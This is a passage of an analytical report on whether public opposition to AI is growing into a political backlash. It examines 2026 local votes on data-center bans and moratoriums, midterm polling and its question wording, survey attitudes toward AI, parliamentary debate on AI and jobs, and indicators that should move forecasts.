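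Two votes later in December allow a further test. Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on banning data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. In Lundry's count, restrictions won all seven votes on moratoriums and all 14 on bans above a size or power threshold. Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each record gives the Hollis measure an 89 percent chance of passing and the Mandan measure a 94 percent chance. The same confidence would not be justified for a measure limiting the use of AI at work, because the record includes no such measure and voters would have no building to picture.

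### Whether data centers moved votes for Congress

Estimates of how much data centers mattered in the congressional elections vary widely, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centers crucial. In a national survey by TrueDot, which OpenAI paid for, 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue in their vote. Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said at an event Mills covered that AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1 percent.

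Voters can call many issues crucial but name only one as the most important. In the NBC poll, about nine in ten also called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country.

TrueDot also tested the effect of wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half first whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. Many people will apparently say an issue influenced their vote unless a survey first gives them an easy way to say it didn't.

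Even the low figures allow for a noticeable effect. Suppose 3 percent of voters care most about data centers and would otherwise split evenly between two candidates. If they all choose the candidate who opposes data centers, that candidate gains 1.5 points of vote share. With 1 percent of voters, the gain is half a point. But many people who dislike data centers don't change their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed having a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

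Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that voters punished President Trump and his party for supporting data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But Democrats also made large gains overall, including a net 262 state legislative seats, so those victories may have had other causes. The Reason article also notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Campaigns may have used those advertisements in harder races, or Republican opponents may have turned against data centers too, so this pattern doesn't show that the advertisements failed.

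A better test would compare the change in votes near proposed data centers with the change in similar places that had no proposal. Many voters may not have known enough to base their vote on the issue. Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans did not know where their House candidate stood on it.

The midterms therefore tested the base-rate step of the procedure but not the effect size. The polls are consistent with fear of job loss producing a gain of around half a point or no gain.

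### Jobs, electricity bills or the building next door

Electricity bills seem to explain more of the opposition to data centers than jobs do. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent chose higher bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. Of these, only harms from AI could include lost jobs, and that answer covers other harms too. Lundry concludes that voters were angry about the cost of living and that data centers were the part of it they could vote against.

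Concern about AI's effects on the environment has also grown. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) report in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53 percent of Americans are extremely or very concerned, up from 41 percent a year earlier.

Distrust also played a part. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said a feeling that politicians weren't listening affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the facilities themselves. In Buchanan's focus groups, some people apparently wondered whether data centers would be used for surveillance or to collect their personal information. Others called the buildings "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". That last complaint is about how few jobs a data center creates rather than how many AI might eliminate.

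According to Saunders, the writer Matthew Yglesias sees campaigns against data centers as ordinary local opposition to building rather than a revolt against AI. Several findings support this view, including a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. Fear of job loss wouldn't produce this pattern, because a data center in Texas can run the software that replaces a clerk in New Jersey.

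People can also support AI development and still not want a data center near their home. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27 percent wanted a pause. But only 29 percent would support a data center within 10 miles of their home.

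But a general dislike of nearby construction doesn't fully explain opposition to data centers. In Politico's polling, opposition to a data center within three miles rose from 28 percent in January to 50 percent in October, and that general dislike can't have grown so fast. More proposed projects and higher electricity bills may explain some of the increase. Many people also object to data centers far from where they live. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51 percent thought new ones were bad for the country and 20 percent thought they were good. Persily argues that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centers.

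The ballots count as backlash, but they are weak evidence about expected job loss. Unlike breaking threshing machines, banning a data center doesn't stop a town's own employers from using the technology.

### What the autumn polls asked

The autumn polls show Americans view AI negatively, but few of the questions were about people's own jobs. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a sixth, and *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) introduces a monthly index based on online polling. The table gives the wording of questions or answers where it affects the result.

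| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June, published in September (Roser) | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel | 52% "more concerned than excited", 9% "more excited than concerned", 37% in the middle |
| Quinnipiac, September (Roser) | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
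| AP-NORC, September (Labow) | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% the right pace |
| Ipsos, October (ABC News) | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| Ipsos, October (ABC News) | Whether AI is good or bad for them personally | 49% bad, 50% good |
| CivicScience, October (Berkowitz) | Whether AI will "create more jobs" | Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 30.4 points |
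| CivicScience, October (Berkowitz) | Whether AI "will lead to faster economic growth" | Positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 points |

Question wording explains much of the variation between polls. In the Pew poll, which offered a middle option, 9 percent gave a positive answer, compared with 42 percent in the Ipsos poll, where almost everyone chose a side. Forecasters should therefore compare answers to the same question over time rather than infer a trend from different polls.

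The gap between the two Ipsos questions matters more for a forecast than the overall pessimism. Americans are more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves, so the version of the calculation in which concern spreads to everyone may be closer to the truth. But almost nobody ranks this general worry first, so it may change few votes.

### How parties and parliaments have taken up AI and work

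Parliaments have started to discuss AI and work, but the subject is still minor. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation, then used a language model to identify those that connected the technology to work. The model agreed with a human coder on 97.8 percent of a validation sample.

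They found 5,317 such speeches, or about one in 285. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent, and the share of AI speeches that were about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Together, these increases mean that speeches on AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent of all speeches.

When speakers proposed a response, they mostly wanted more AI. Investment and help with adoption made up 55.2 percent of the responses mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and training 20.6 percent. Compensation, which may have helped Spain's governing party in the coal regions, made up only 2.3 percent. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to organise conflict over it.

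The radical left is the clearest supporter of restriction, and about nine in ten of its speeches that took a clear view of AI and work described AI as a threat. Radical-right parties sounded much like mainstream conservatives and mostly described it as an opportunity. This matters for forecasts that apply the European robot estimates to AI. Workers who fear AI might still vote for the radical right, as workers exposed to robots did when those parties were better known for opposing immigration. But if the parties then promote AI in parliament, those votes won't lead to AI restrictions.

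American politicians have acted faster on data centers than on jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, and New York's governor approved a one-year statewide moratorium on new projects. The work-related bills in a dataset of state bills that Hall compiled by May 2026 mostly limited the use of AI to monitor workers or make automated decisions about them, and none addressed mass displacement. Voters don't clearly favor either party on AI. Labow reports that 23 percent trust the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

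### Hall's forecast and the prediction markets

Hall makes one of the few specific forecasts of a backlash. He expects it to begin if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame. He calls the threshold arbitrary, but bases his reasoning on estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each point of unemployment. Those estimates come mainly from periods when the whole economy was weak, and voters might react differently if jobs disappeared during a boom.

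The unemployed could not easily produce such a loss of votes alone. If unemployment rises by 2 points, the newly unemployed are at most about 2 percent of voters, and nearly all of them would have to abandon the president's party for it to lose 2 points. Hall cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that people judge the economy partly by what happens to others like themselves. An employed accountant might therefore change her vote after several other accountants lose their jobs.

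The local votes in November don't settle whether Hall was right that the backlash had yet to begin. He defines backlash as demands for concrete, punitive policies, and he doubted in May that opposition to data centers was mainly about AI. If data-center bans count, the backlash came without any large rise in unemployment, but it hasn't come if only a revolt over jobs counts. His forecast has no end date, and nobody can score it until unemployment rises and someone decides what counts as a clear narrative.

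Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have been little help in forecasting backlash. In May 2026, Saunders listed prices on the betting site Polymarket that implied a 17 percent chance of an AI bubble bursting by the end of the year and a 13 percent chance that OpenAI would announce artificial general intelligence before 2027. Neither market was about public backlash, and traders had bet only $68,000 on the second. A market on whether any state will limit the replacement of workers by AI before 2028, for example, would be useful.

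### Indicators that should move a forecast

The most informative sign of a backlash over jobs would be a restriction on the use of AI at work, such as a strike clause or a ballot measure, because people who oppose a data center because it is nearby would have little reason to support such a restriction. More bans on data centers should raise forecasts of further bans much more than forecasts of a backlash over jobs.

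| Indicator | Recent reading | What should raise a forecast of backlash over jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' expected chance of losing their own job to AI | 20 percent within two years, on average | A rise of several points on the same question |
| Voters who name AI or data centers as their main issue | 1 to 3 percent | A rise to 10 percent, especially if they give jobs as the reason |
| Employment of young workers in exposed occupations | Well behind that of other young workers | The gap spreading to experienced workers |
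| Blame for unemployment | Few surveys ask | More people blaming AI than trade, immigration or the government |
| Parliamentary speeches on AI and work | About 0.6 percent in early 2026 | A large party other than the radical left calling for restriction |

Other signs should lower the forecast. Trump has urged developers to pay a "dividend" to the communities where they build, and says that unpopular data centers have become very popular once there was a deal. Researchers could test this by comparing how opposition changes in towns that receive such payments and in similar towns that don't. If opposition falls sharply after the payments, local costs were probably the main complaint, but if it barely changes, distrust of AI and the companies behind it becomes a more likely explanation.
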